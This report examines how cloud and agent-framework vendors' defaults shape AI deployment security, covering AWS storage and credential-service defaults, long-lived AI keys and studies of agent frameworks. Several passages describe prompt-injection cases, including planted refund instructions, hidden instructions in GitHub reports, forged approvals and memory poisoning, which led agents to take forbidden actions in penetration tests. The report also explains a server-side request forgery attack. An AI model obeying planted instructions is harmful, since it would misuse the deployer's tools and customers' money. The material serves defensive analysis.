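# How infrastructure and tooling vendors shape de facto security standards for AI deployment

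## Which vendors stand between an AI model and its users, and what is a de facto standard?

A company that uses AI to answer its customers' messages, called the deployer, seldom builds the whole system itself. A model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model and offers access to it. The model here is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Cloud companies, security firms and open-source projects supply several layers of software between the model and the customer. This software logs users in, passes instructions to the model, stores credentials, filters text and keeps records.

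All of this software comes with default settings, formats and worked examples. If most deployers keep them, the vendors' choices become a de facto standard, meaning the usual way of securing AI, whether or not a legislature or standards committee has considered the question.

### One refund request, layer by layer

For example, an online shop might use a customer-service agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, running code or, in this case, issuing refunds. A customer writes that a $150 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Most of the detail below comes from designs for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which has documented this kind of agent at length.

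The message first reaches the shop's own application, a web page with a chat box. The shop writes the page but rents the services that protect it. In one support-agent design from AWS, these services control who may talk to the agent and how often. A service named Cognito signs the customer in, and a firewall limits the number of requests. Cognito then issues a token, a string of characters that later layers accept as proof of the customer's identity.

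The orchestration framework comes next. It is the software that runs the agent and passes it instructions, tools, memory and credentials. Examples include LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the open-source Strands Agents. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Move your AI agents from proof of concept to production*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, pairs Strands with a Claude model and three tools, one of which looks up the return policy. In the kettle example, the framework combines the customer's message with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may request. The choice of tools matters a good deal, as does the credential the agent uses to call them, because an agent running under one powerful service account can refund anybody. The service that hosts the agent can limit this access. AWS's AgentCore Runtime checks the customer's token again and opens a separate session for each user,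 according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

Few companies build all the software between an AI model and its users themselves. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a small survey of 107 enterprises, in which 70% used Microsoft's agent platforms, 68% used OpenAI's Agents SDK and 47% used Anthropic's Claude Platform. Only 22% ran any orchestration software of their own, and they ran it alongside vendors' tools.

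Many deployers put a gateway between the framework and the model. Requests to models or tools pass through this service, which holds keys, applies rules and keeps logs. *AI Gateway Patterns* points out that without a gateway, the application's code contains the keys to the model provider's service. According to MLflow's *AI Gateway*, a gateway usually authenticates a request, checks it against rate limits and a spending budget, and then routes it to a model. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways* lists three kinds of supplier: older companies that manage ordinary software interfaces and have added AI features, AI platforms with a built-in gateway, and specialists whose product is wholly or partly open source.

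A guardrail inspects the message before it reaches the model. Guardrails are filters that flag, change or block a model's inputs or outputs. They can run in the gateway, in the framework or as a separate cloud service. The one in AWS's support design screens out harmful content, removes card and Social Security numbers, keeps the agent on topic and tries to catch prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, the kettle customer might paste in a paragraph claiming that the store manager has lifted all refund limits. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change*, by a group of software architects, describes a similar case in which a hidden prompt in a customer's message leads a support agent to expose internal information.

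Guardrails of this kind seldom give a plain yes or no. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes an AWS setup in which the guardrail returns a score from 0 to 1 and a written rule compares that score with a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many honest customers to turn away in order to stop more attacks.

The model then processes the bundle and, for the kettle, returns a structured request to run a tool called something like "process_refund" with an amount of 150. The model provider's training affects how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction, and the shop can do little about that beyond choosing another model.

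Before any money moves, the tool request passes through a gateway again, often in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In the AWS design that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, a small program at the gateway checks whether the user's role allows the tool, and replaces the user's token with a narrower one that covers only data from the user's organisation. A policy engine then checks the call against written rules. The kettle refund meets one such rule in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which permits a refund if the caller holds the role of refund agent and the amount is below 200.

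This check can stop attacks that a login and a filter miss. As the InfoQ architects note, a token issued before an injection attack remains valid after it, so a hijacked agent still passes every identity check, but a rule about the action itself can refuse the refund. Mantel Group's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* warns that people often confuse guardrails, which cover what the model says, with policy, which covers what the agent does. An agent can produce acceptable text while calling a tool it should never touch.

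Finally, the model drafts a reply, the output filters check it, and the customer learns that the money is on its way. The gateway also writes a record. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, this contains the number of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), the cost, the response time, the user or team behind the request and the guardrails that were triggered. That is enough for billing and a rough audit, but it doesn't show why the agent chose to pay, so InfoQ recommends logging the request, the decision and the action together. The logging settings determine in advance what an investigator can reconstruct after something goes wrong.

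The shop may have written only the web page, the standing instructions and the refund limit, while others supplied the rest. Cloud computing made a formal version of this split common, called the shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between a service provider and its customer.

### Telling a de facto standard from its neighbours

A de facto standard is a practice that most organisations follow because it is built into products and has become customary, even though no law or formal standards body requires it. A formal standard is a specification adopted by a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and a law may refer to it. A legal requirement binds people even if most of them ignore it. A "best practice" is a recommendation, and few organisations may follow it even if many approve of it. A market leader's habit is only one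 large company's practice until other companies' products start to depend on it.

*Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* (Belleflamme, 2000) describes formal standards as higher in quality and more legitimate than de facto ones, but slower to develop. That delay is a drawback in AI tooling, where the InfoQ architects expect that parts of the software a company connects today may look different in twelve months.

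How a standard came about matters more for security than for business strategy, because it determines who examined the choice and who can reverse it. A vendor can change a default (the setting a product uses when the customer changes nothing) in its next release without a committee vote. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* deliberately ignores how standards came about and treats all of them, from national standards to one company's proprietary format, as ways of "setting a market direction", which works well enough for business strategy.

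A practice can be a de facto standard even if nobody endorses it, because the definition depends on what most organisations do, not what they approve of. For example, OpenAI publishes a guardrails library in which a developer must turn on "strict mode" to get an error whenever a guardrail fails to run. OpenAI's heading for that option is "Fail-Secure Mode", so the company presumably does not consider leaving it off the safer course. If nearly every developer leaves it off anyway, that setting would be a de facto standard, but it is only a candidate without a count of the developers who turn strict mode on.

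OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model is easier to classify as a de facto standard. It began as one company's convention, but *AI Gateway Patterns* reports that LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, now provides access to more than 100 model providers through it. A developer may therefore use the format without ever buying anything from OpenAI.

A document can also be called a standard without being one. In September 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The document is a proposal for now, because OWASP is not a formal standards body of the kind described above and a majority of deployers is unlikely to have adopted something so new.

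### Four ways to set one

Vendors have four main channels for turning their own choices into everyone's practice.

Default settings are the least visible way for vendors to set a de facto standard. They apply when customers do nothing, and customers tend to leave them alone for reasons that have little to do with security. Strict mode and built-in spending limits are two examples. In the survey that Plumb reported, 30% of enterprises relied on the platform's own budget caps or throttling to control an agent's costs.

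Interface formats become de facto standards through compatibility. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models this as a game between two firms that each prefer a different technology. If they choose different technologies, each gets a payoff of B. If they choose the same one, each gets C, and the firm that preferred it gets an additional D. As long as C is larger than B, agreeing on either technology is stable, because neither firm gains by switching alone. The larger D is, the harder the firms fight over which technology to adopt. Nothing in the game guarantees that the more secure format wins.

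MCP has gone far toward becoming a de facto standard. Security Boulevard's *Connect AWS Bedrock AgentCore to an OAuth Protected MCP Server* (2026) lists support for it from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Anthropic, and argues that a deployer who places its security checks in front of MCP traffic can switch agent frameworks by changing a configuration file. A shared format can therefore weaken lock-in, the state in which leaving a vendor costs more than the better alternative is worth. A proprietary format strengthens lock-in, and Farrell and Simcoe observe that platform leaders with many existing customers favour designs that keep switching costs high.

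They also say that when nobody agrees on a standard, users run several incompatible systems side by side or buy converters. AI deployers do both. The median enterprise in Plumb's survey ran three orchestration platforms, and a gateway like LiteLLM is in effect a converter. This somewhat limits any single vendor's influence, because a company with three platforms has three sets of defaults. The practices most likely to become general are the ones all three share.

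Sample code and reference designs (a vendor's drawing of how the parts should fit together) spread when developers copy them. Vendors' favourite example is customer service. OpenAI's *Builder Bootcamp* teaches developers with a support agent, and OpenAI has also released an airline-support demonstration that teams may freely adapt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* reported that the demonstration has two guardrails, one against off-topic questions and one against attempts to manipulate the model. Teams that build on it inherit both. Developers can also copy specific limits, such as those in AWS's *Policy Integration*, where the sample caps refunds at 500 and includes a ready-made emergency rule that forbids all refunds. Weaker practices spread in the same way. The support assistant in an AWS launch post has access to customer ID numbers, and its standing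 instructions ask the model not to mention them. Developers who copy that instruction get much weaker protection than an access control would provide, because it is only a request to the model.

Published checklists reach people who don't work on the code, such as buyers and auditors. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications in the first 48 hours. Downloads are weak evidence of practice, and the way vendors describe their products is better evidence. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a product directory, lets buyers sort entries by the risks on its lists, and Aqua Security's entry describes its product as addressing the top ten. Once buyers shop by the list, vendors have a harder time selling protection against risks that aren't on it.

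### The size of the market

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Gateways account for $251 million of the 2026 figure and AI application security for $508 million, but nearly half falls under "other", which makes the breakdown less informative. According to CFOtech UK, the total covers tools that protect AI models, applications and internal use, but not security products that merely use AI. The total understates the vendors' reach, because a free framework can shape thousands of deployments without adding to spending.

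TrueFoundry's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways 2025* (2026) quotes Gartner as estimating that 25% of software teams building applications on more than one model used an AI gateway in 2025, and projecting that 70% will by 2028. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, and the estimates cover only the teams that most need one.

Counts of products vary with what each compiler includes. The most careful is the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, which the security executive Lenny Zeltser maintains with Sounil Yu. It had 239 products when Zeltser described it. They include only products that are generally available or in public preview, and they check vendors' claims against public sources, a step for which Zeltser uses AI tools. OWASP's directory has 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries, but some companies appear several times and OWASP does not call it comprehensive. The Agent Security Index, a directory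 of uncertain authorship that covers only tools for agents, had 102 in November 2026. The highest count is in *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), compiled by the vendor Prompt Security, which listed 457 companies by October 2026. The number of products has grown quickly. OWASP's first guide to them identified fewer than 30, and ReversingLabs put the number at nearly 200 by the guide's edition for the second quarter of 2026.

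The distribution of products may matter more than their number. Almost half of those in Zeltser and Yu's catalog protect the data that passes through a running system, such as prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory. Only nine help with responding to an attack on an AI system, and two with recovering from one. Zeltser attributes this to response and recovery depending more on people than on technology. That seems right, but it means that people who learn security practice from products will learn more about protection than about response and recovery. The shop can choose among about a hundred filters for the kettle message, but it will find few products to help it clean up if a planted instruction gets past them and the agent pays out a few hundred false refunds overnight.

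## How does a default setting become a standard?

Customers have at least four reasons to leave a default alone. Changing a setting takes effort, the default looks like the vendor's advice, many customers don't know they have a choice, and those who do know may be afraid of breaking something.

People keep defaults even when changing them takes almost no effort, so effort can't be the whole explanation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some saw a preset answer, which they could change with a click. When the preset was no, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when it was yes. Of those who had to choose without a preset, 79% agreed to donate.

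Some of the rest probably comes from people treating a default as advice. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation rose, and many of the new employees kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Software customers can also take a default as advice, which is risky because the vendor may have chosen it to keep old programs working or to get new customers started quickly.

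These savers were deciding for themselves, in their spare time. A company that rents servers has engineers, and often security staff whose job is to look for bad settings, which might help it choose better. But it also has problems that savers mostly don't. A developer who creates a server with a script copied from a tutorial may never see the setting. And if an engineer tightens a setting on a running server and an old program stops working, customers notice at once, whereas the attack that the old setting allowed may never come.

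AWS has changed two important security defaults in recent years. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has published figures on its customers' settings before and after the changes.

### The block on public storage

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Buckets that anyone on the internet could read have caused many well-known data leaks. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets and the files in them have always been private by default, although people sometimes say this began in 2023. A customer had to open a bucket to the public, and plenty did so by accident. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) suggests that this can happen when a team, after too many "access denied" errors, writes a looser access rule than it needs.

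In 2018 AWS added a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides rules that make a storage bucket public. When the setting is on, an attempt to grant public access to the bucket fails with an error. A customer who wants a public bucket must first turn the setting off, which requires a separate permission.

In April 2023, AWS made this block automatic for all new buckets. Its web console already turned the block on, so the change mattered for buckets that customers create through scripts and other software. AWS (2023) had announced the change on December 13, 2022, began it on April 5, and completed it in every region by April 28. A careless access rule is no longer enough to expose a new bucket, because someone must also remove the block.

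The results were mixed. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which covers thousands of organisations, the share of buckets under a block rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Datadog credits both the new default and wider awareness of the problem. But the share of buckets that were actually public hardly moved, from 1.5% to 1.48%. The new default did nothing about buckets that were already public, and some of those are public on purpose. (Datadog left out buckets that customers had set up as websites, but there are other reasons to publish a file.)

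Microsoft made a similar change on its Azure cloud for storage accounts created after November 2023. The share of public containers there fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, and Datadog concluded that secure defaults are "extremely powerful". That conclusion fits the Azure figures better than the S3 ones, but even on Azure the default may not explain the whole drop. If it had worked only by keeping new containers private, the total number of containers would have had to nearly double. Customers probably also made some old public containers private or deleted them.

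A year later, Christophe Tafani-Dereeper, a researcher at Datadog, reported that adoption of public-access blocks on S3 was levelling off. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) points out that the automatic block doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023. Customers can protect those by turning on the block for a whole account, but again, they have to do this themselves.

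### The credential service for virtual machines

The other AWS default concerns virtual machines, which customers rent as slices of larger computers. Programs on a virtual machine often need credentials, for example to read a bucket. AWS supplies temporary ones through the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS), which normally only programs on the machine can reach, at the fixed address 169.254.169.254.

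An attacker can get around this by making a program on the machine send the request. Suppose a website lets users enter the address of a picture and then fetches it. The attacker enters the address of the credential service instead. The website, which runs on the machine, fetches the credentials and displays them, and the attacker can then use them from anywhere. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) describes it as common among cloud attackers, and Datadog's 2022 study attributes the breach of the bank Capital One to it.

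In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the service, IMDSv2, to stop such attacks. The original version answers any simple request. In the new one, a program must first get a secret token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use, and then attach the token to every later request. An attacker who can only choose which address the website fetches can't send the PUT request or attach the token. AWS didn't rely on a fixed password-like label because some flaws also let attackers attach extra information to a request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that the PUT request and token together protect against the vast majority of the real flaws the company had analysed.

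AWS added another safeguard for machines that customers have misconfigured so that they relay network traffic. Every network packet carries a counter that drops by one at each relay, and the network discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. AWS set the counter on the token's packets to 1 instead of a typical value such as 64, so the token reaches programs on the machine but is discarded before it can leave.

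The new version protects a machine only if the old one is off. If the machine answers both kinds of request, an attacker can use the old kind, even if every legitimate program on the machine has moved to the new one. At launch AWS left both versions on, and customers had to turn off the old one themselves. AWS recommended allowing only the new version, but it also called the old one "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it.

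Few customers set their virtual machines to accept only the new version. The table shows the share of machines in Datadog's samples that were set this way, next to the changes that AWS had made or planned by the time of each sample.

| Year | Machines enforcing IMDSv2 | AWS's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | Both versions on unless the customer turns one off |
| 2023 | 21% | New version only on machines running Amazon Linux 2023 (from March 2023) |
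| 2024 | 32% | New version only for quick launches from the web console (from November 2023); optional account-wide setting (from March 2024); new version only for newly released machine types (planned for mid-2024) |
| 2025 | About half | No further steps in the plan AWS published in 2023 |

The 2022 figure comes from Datadog's finding that 93% of machines did not enforce the new version, almost three years after its release. The 21% comes from Datadog (2023), and Tafani-Dereeper reported "one in two" for 2025. Datadog's 2026 study gives no figure. Its 2024 study also includes a figure of 47%, which is easy to confuse with the 32%. The 47% is the average of each organisation's share of protected machines, so a firm with ten machines counted as much as one with ten thousand. It is higher than the 32% because organisations with many machines tended to protect a smaller share of them.

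AWS's own changes came slowly. *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (AWS, 2023) lists them from 2019 onward, starting with checks that other companies' products on its marketplace could work with the new version. The account-wide setting of March 2024 considerably reduced the work for customers, who no longer had to configure each machine or its template. But they still had to switch it on separately for each region (AWS, 2024). A practitioner who had contributed code to support the setting complained on the blog christophetd that it "still leaves us with insecure defaults by default".

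Other suppliers helped to spread the safer choice. In late 2022 AWS began letting the publisher of a machine image, the template from which a new virtual machine starts, require the new version on every machine made from it. SUSE's *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access* describes how the company, which sells a version of Linux, coordinated with AWS to change the images for its new releases. SUSE reasoned that the old version would eventually disappear. The Fedora Project, which produces a free version of Linux, proposed the same switch. Customers who started a machine from such an image got the protection without knowing there had been a choice.

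According to Plerion's *Ensure that EC2 Metadata Service only allows IMDSv2*, the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, also recommended the setting in the January 2024 edition of its AWS benchmark, a widely used checklist. Datadog and other vendors sell scanners that report a machine as misconfigured if it still accepts the old version. An engineer who leaves the old version on then has to explain why to whoever reads the report.

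IMDSv2 was therefore recommended for years before it became common. When the benchmark came out, Datadog's latest figure was still 21%, so the de facto standard was the setting that AWS and the Center for Internet Security advised against.

### Why older machines lag

In Datadog's 2024 sample, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks enforced the new version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

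A new default usually applies to new machines, and someone has to change the old ones by hand. Datadog Security Labs' *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) explains why that is hard. An engineer must first find out which programs still use the old version. One AWS tool counts old-style requests on each machine but doesn't show which program sent them. Another identifies the programs but takes a lot of work to install across a large company. The engineer must then find each program's owner, which may require tracing the program to its source code and checking who last edited it. The owners must update the code or an outdated library and release the program again. The engineer can safely turn off the old version only after these steps, and a mistake at any point may interrupt an important service.

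Datadog sells a product that makes this search easier, but its rule for detecting the old version was off by default.

For many machines, the risk of breaking something was small. Datadog found that 70% had used only the new version during the previous two weeks, although just 32% enforced it. At least 38% of all machines, more than half of the unprotected ones, could therefore probably have turned off the old version without trouble, though a program that runs once a month could still have needed it. The owners of these machines either didn't know about the setting, didn't get around to changing it or didn't know that the change was safe. Fear of breaking things can hold a company back even when nothing would break, because most of the work is checking whether anything would.

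The age of the machines explains only part of the shortfall. In 2024, 58% of the newest machines still accepted the old version, nearly five years after AWS introduced the replacement. AWS's plan for mid-2024 covered only newly released machine types, so customers who kept ordering an older type could still get the old default. In 2025, Tafani-Dereeper wrote that new machines still often allow both versions.

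### What these figures can show about cause

Datadog's samples show clearly that most customers didn't turn on a free protection that AWS recommended. They are weaker evidence that changes to the defaults caused the later improvement.

The organisations are all Datadog customers, which the company acknowledged in 2022 while arguing that they were varied enough to represent AWS users in general. They may not be, because companies that pay for security monitoring probably manage their settings better than average. The share of protected machines among all AWS users was therefore probably lower. The sample also grew from about 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands in later years, and Datadog did not follow the same machines over time, so some of the rise could come from a change in who was in the sample.

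Awareness of the problem was also rising over this period. The share of protected machines tripled between 2022 and 2023, before AWS changed its web console or offered the account-wide setting. The new default in Amazon Linux 2023 may explain some of that increase, but so may articles, scanners and worried security teams. Comparing new and old machines in the same year is more informative, because a company's security team knows about the problem in both cases. But new machines were both more likely to get the safe default and easier to configure safely by hand, so this comparison still mixes two causes.

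AWS could run a much better test than an outside company like Datadog, which has to rely on yearly snapshots. AWS moved its regions to the new S3 default over about three weeks, so it could use its records to compare buckets created in the same week with and without the automatic block.

Customers sometimes override a default in large numbers. AWS's version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, keeps no audit logs unless the customer turns them on. Datadog found in 2024 that over a quarter of these installations had no such logs, so up to three quarters had them. A default seems to matter less when customers already want the feature it leaves off. An engineer investigating a fault will soon notice that the logs are missing, but nothing about a working server would lead them to check the version of its credential service.

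When a default grants too much access, customers have even less reason to notice, because everything works. In Datadog's 2024 sample, 33% of Google Cloud virtual machines had sensitive permissions that came from a default account and its settings, down only slightly from 37% a year earlier.

### Long-lived keys for AI services

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which examines how companies log in to AI models hosted by cloud providers. Its data is from September 2026 and again covers thousands of customers.

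A program can prove its identity to such a service in two main ways. It can present a long-lived key, a string of characters that works like a password until somebody revokes it, or the cloud provider can vouch for the program and issue credentials that soon expire. Keys are convenient because a developer can paste one into a program and start work, but a thief can use a stolen key just as easily. Datadog reports that criminals steal keys to AI services and resell the access. Some may also want the keys for distillation, training one model on another's outputs. If a thief stole the key belonging to the online shop with the refund agent, they could run up the shop's bill. The shop's gateway and guardrails wouldn't help, because the thief's requests would go straight to the model provider.

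On Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models and tools, each new resource (a customer's own instance of the service) comes with long-lived keys enabled by default. Datadog found that 97% of organisations on Azure leave them enabled. Only 17% of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, AWS's equivalent, use its long-lived keys. For Google's Gemini models, the figure is nearly half.

The Azure figure counts organisations where long-lived keys are available, while the other two count organisations that use them, so the figures don't show that Azure's customers are almost six times as likely as Bedrock's to rely on such keys. An Azure customer whose programs all log in with short-lived credentials would still be among the 97% if it had never disabled the keys. Datadog doesn't define any of the three figures in its notes on methods, so it is unclear whether an organisation with twenty Foundry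 resources counts towards the 97% if it left the keys on in only one. A fair comparison would need the share of Azure organisations whose programs log in with a key.

The 97% is still good evidence of how completely a default can prevail. Leaving the keys on is close to universal, at least among Datadog's customers, though hardly anyone would defend it as a security practice. Datadog advises companies to use short-lived credentials wherever the service supports them. There is no such count for OpenAI's strict mode.

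An unused key also carries some risk, because a developer in a hurry can easily start using it, and it may then stay in use for a long time. In Datadog's data, which aren't specific to AI, 30% of AWS users had keys more than three years old in 2026, up from 20% in 2023. In Google's cloud the share rose from about 17% to 29%, while on Azure it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

### How long an old default lasts

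Suppose a vendor switched to a safe default, but only for new resources. A simple calculation shows roughly how long the old default would last. Suppose also that the fleet has a fixed size and 97% of its resources are unsafe. The 97% is Datadog's figure, used here for illustration, although Datadog counted organisations, not resources. Each year the owners replace 30% of the fleet, chosen at random, and override the safe default on 3% of the new resources, perhaps because an old program needs the old setting.

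After three years, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of the original resources are still running, and 97% of those are unsafe. The other 65.7% of the fleet is new, and 3% of that is unsafe. The total is

0.97 × 0.7³ + 0.03 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 0.35.

The unsafe share of the fleet is 69% one year after the vendor fixes the default, 49% after two years, about 35% after three and 19% after five. It eventually approaches 3%, the share that customers deliberately keep as exceptions.

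Real fleets probably improve more slowly than this, because companies don't replace machines at random and tend to leave alone the old servers that nobody understands. If a fifth of the fleet never gets replaced, and the owners still replace 30% of the total each year from the rest, about 40% is unsafe after three years. More importantly, the unsafe share never falls below about 22%.

Growth lowers the percentage of resources that are unsafe. If the original fleet also grows by 50% a year, only about 13% of it is unsafe after three years. But it still has as many old unsafe resources running as the fleet of fixed size, and an attacker needs only one of them. Use of AI services is growing fast. In the year to September 2026, the share of Datadog's Azure customers that use cloud-hosted AI went from 11% to 16%, and the share of its AWS customers went from 13% to 21%. When use is growing this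 way, a vendor that fixes a default early leaves fewer old resources behind than one that waits.

A vendor could also apply the safe setting to resources that already exist. AWS did not do this with either the S3 block or IMDSv2, and the reason may have been that it would break existing programs. Based on Datadog's figures, turning off the old credential service everywhere in September 2024 might have left programs on up to 30% of virtual machines unable to get their credentials.

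## What do agent frameworks and tool protocols protect by default?

AWS offered a safer credential service in 2019 but left customers to switch to it. Agent frameworks often require more work, because developers have to write the protection themselves.

Suppose the online shop splits its refund agent into a main agent that talks to customers, a sub-agent that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. The framework's defaults then settle several questions for the shop:

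- Which credential does the agent hold? It could be a key to the whole payment system or a pass for one customer's orders.
- Do sub-agents inherit it? The order-lookup agent has no need to pay anyone, but it can if the framework hands on the main agent's key.
- What decides whether a tool call goes ahead? It could be a written rule, such as a $200 limit on refunds, or the model's own judgement.
- Where does code run? An agent can run code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access to the rest of the machine, or with all the powers of the account that started it.
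- Does the control panel demand a login? If it doesn't, anyone who can reach it over the network may be able to start jobs.

If planted text takes over the order-lookup agent, these settings determine whether the shop gets a few odd replies or loses money.

### Four frameworks and eight requirements

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what somebody delegated to it.

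Dantuluri and Sundi consider four threats. Planted text may make an agent use its legitimate powers for the attacker, or use powers that its task doesn't need. A thief may steal a credential and use it from elsewhere. A compromised sub-agent may hold far more power than its job requires. They derive eight requirements from these threats and score three frameworks and MCP on what each provides by default.

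| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP's authorisation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Every power traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Each hand-over can only narrow the powers | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless elsewhere | No | Partly |
| Credentials soon expire | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Withdrawing a power takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
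| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | No | No |
| Software outside the model decides what is allowed | No | Partly |

None of the four fully prevented any of the threats by default. MCP's rules gave partial protection against stolen credentials.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph. They replaced the model with a script that always made the forbidden tool call, and LangGraph executed it. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Inspection is a reasonable way to find a missing check, but it shows less about how a finished application would behave.

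The MCP column is less certain than the others. Another table in the paper, which compares MCP with other standards, marks three of the eight requirements differently. The MCP scores are also generous, because they apply only to servers that follow MCP's optional authorisation rules.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells the kind of controls they found missing. But they also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, none of these checked the details of a tool call, such as the amount of a refund, against a fixed rule before running it.

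As a remedy, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It gives each sub-agent a narrower, short-lived token tied to that sub-agent's identity, and checks every tool call against the token. In a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 of them on average. With a shared credential it could take all 8,100, but only because the simulation was set up so that the shared credential allowed every action.

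The more informative result is the time each check took, about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop. A call to a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so speed is a poor reason to leave such checks out. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the real burden is running the program and the identity system behind it, which a small company may not have.

Such a program also could not tell an honest refund from a dishonest one, so a hijacked agent with permission to refund up to $200 could still pay a false claim for $150. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected their program to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

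### Who wrote the check?

A script shows what a framework permits, but not how often a real model would attempt it. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve experiments that used a real model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can operate its owner's computer. An attack counted as a success only if the forbidden effect occurred. The table covers the ten experiments in which the attacker wanted the agent to do something.

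| What the attacker wanted | Result | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Open a secret file during a summarising task (two experiments) | Three of four wordings failed everywhere; the other worked in all but AutoGen | The model's judgement |
| Combine permitted tools to reach a secret file | Worked in all four | No rule tied the tools to the task |
| Swap a file after the agent had checked its location | Worked in all four | The check came too early |
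| Read a file outside the assigned folder | Failed in all four | Location checks, or a sandbox in OpenClaw |
| Run a destructive command | Failed in all four | An approval step in LangChain; the model's refusal in the others |
| Pass a disguised instruction from a restricted component to a privileged one | Worked in three; LangChain created the file under a wrong name | No check at the hand-over |
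| Open a remote connection through a second agent | Failed in all four | A filter on the command tool |
| Forge a delegated request or a reviewer's approval (two experiments) | Worked in all four without a check; failed in all four with one | A check that the researchers added |

The forgery experiments are the most useful for judging defaults. All four frameworks failed without the extra check and passed with it, so having the check mattered more than which framework was used. Lazer and colleagues therefore decline to call any of the four intrinsically safer.

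The destructive command failed in all four frameworks. In LangChain, the model accepted the planted command, but an approval step that the researchers had configured stopped it. In the other three, the model declined, which protects the shop only until someone finds wording that the model accepts.

Two further experiments used planted false information instead of commands. The agents repeated false claims from the current conversation in 67% to 93% of their answers, depending on the framework, and false claims from long-term memory in 45% to 49%. OpenClaw had the lowest rate in both experiments but also the lowest accuracy on untampered questions, so it may have repeated less information of any kind, true or false.

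The model is old, and a newer one might refuse more of these requests. That would change the results that depended on the model's judgement, but it wouldn't add the missing checks.

The four frameworks do include features that developers can use to build protection. LangChain lets developers insert their own checks before a tool runs, LangGraph can pause for approval, AutoGen can give each agent its own set of tools, and OpenClaw has tool policies and a configurable sandbox. These features don't contradict the column of "No" in Dantuluri and Sundi's scores, which describe the frameworks before a developer configures them.

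### What two commercial teams assumed

Commercial developers do not always add the missing checks, even though they have reviews and coding standards. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that their team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. In both cases, the team ran its own commands on the system that hosted the agents.

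One product used an agent to propose fixes for bugs reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone allowed to file a report could plant instructions for the agent in it and use formatting to hide them from human readers. The agent could run only approved commands, but some of these had little-known features that could launch other commands. Testers who exploited this could reach stored copies of code from other projects that used the product.

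Several of the developers' assumptions failed. They believed that a user who sent a report to the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. The developers also trusted the company's cloud systems because other applications had run there safely, but monitoring there didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

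The other product let customers build their own agents and run unrestricted code. Its developers treated it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But the playground itself ran on the company's machines, with unrestricted internet access and data left over from earlier sessions.

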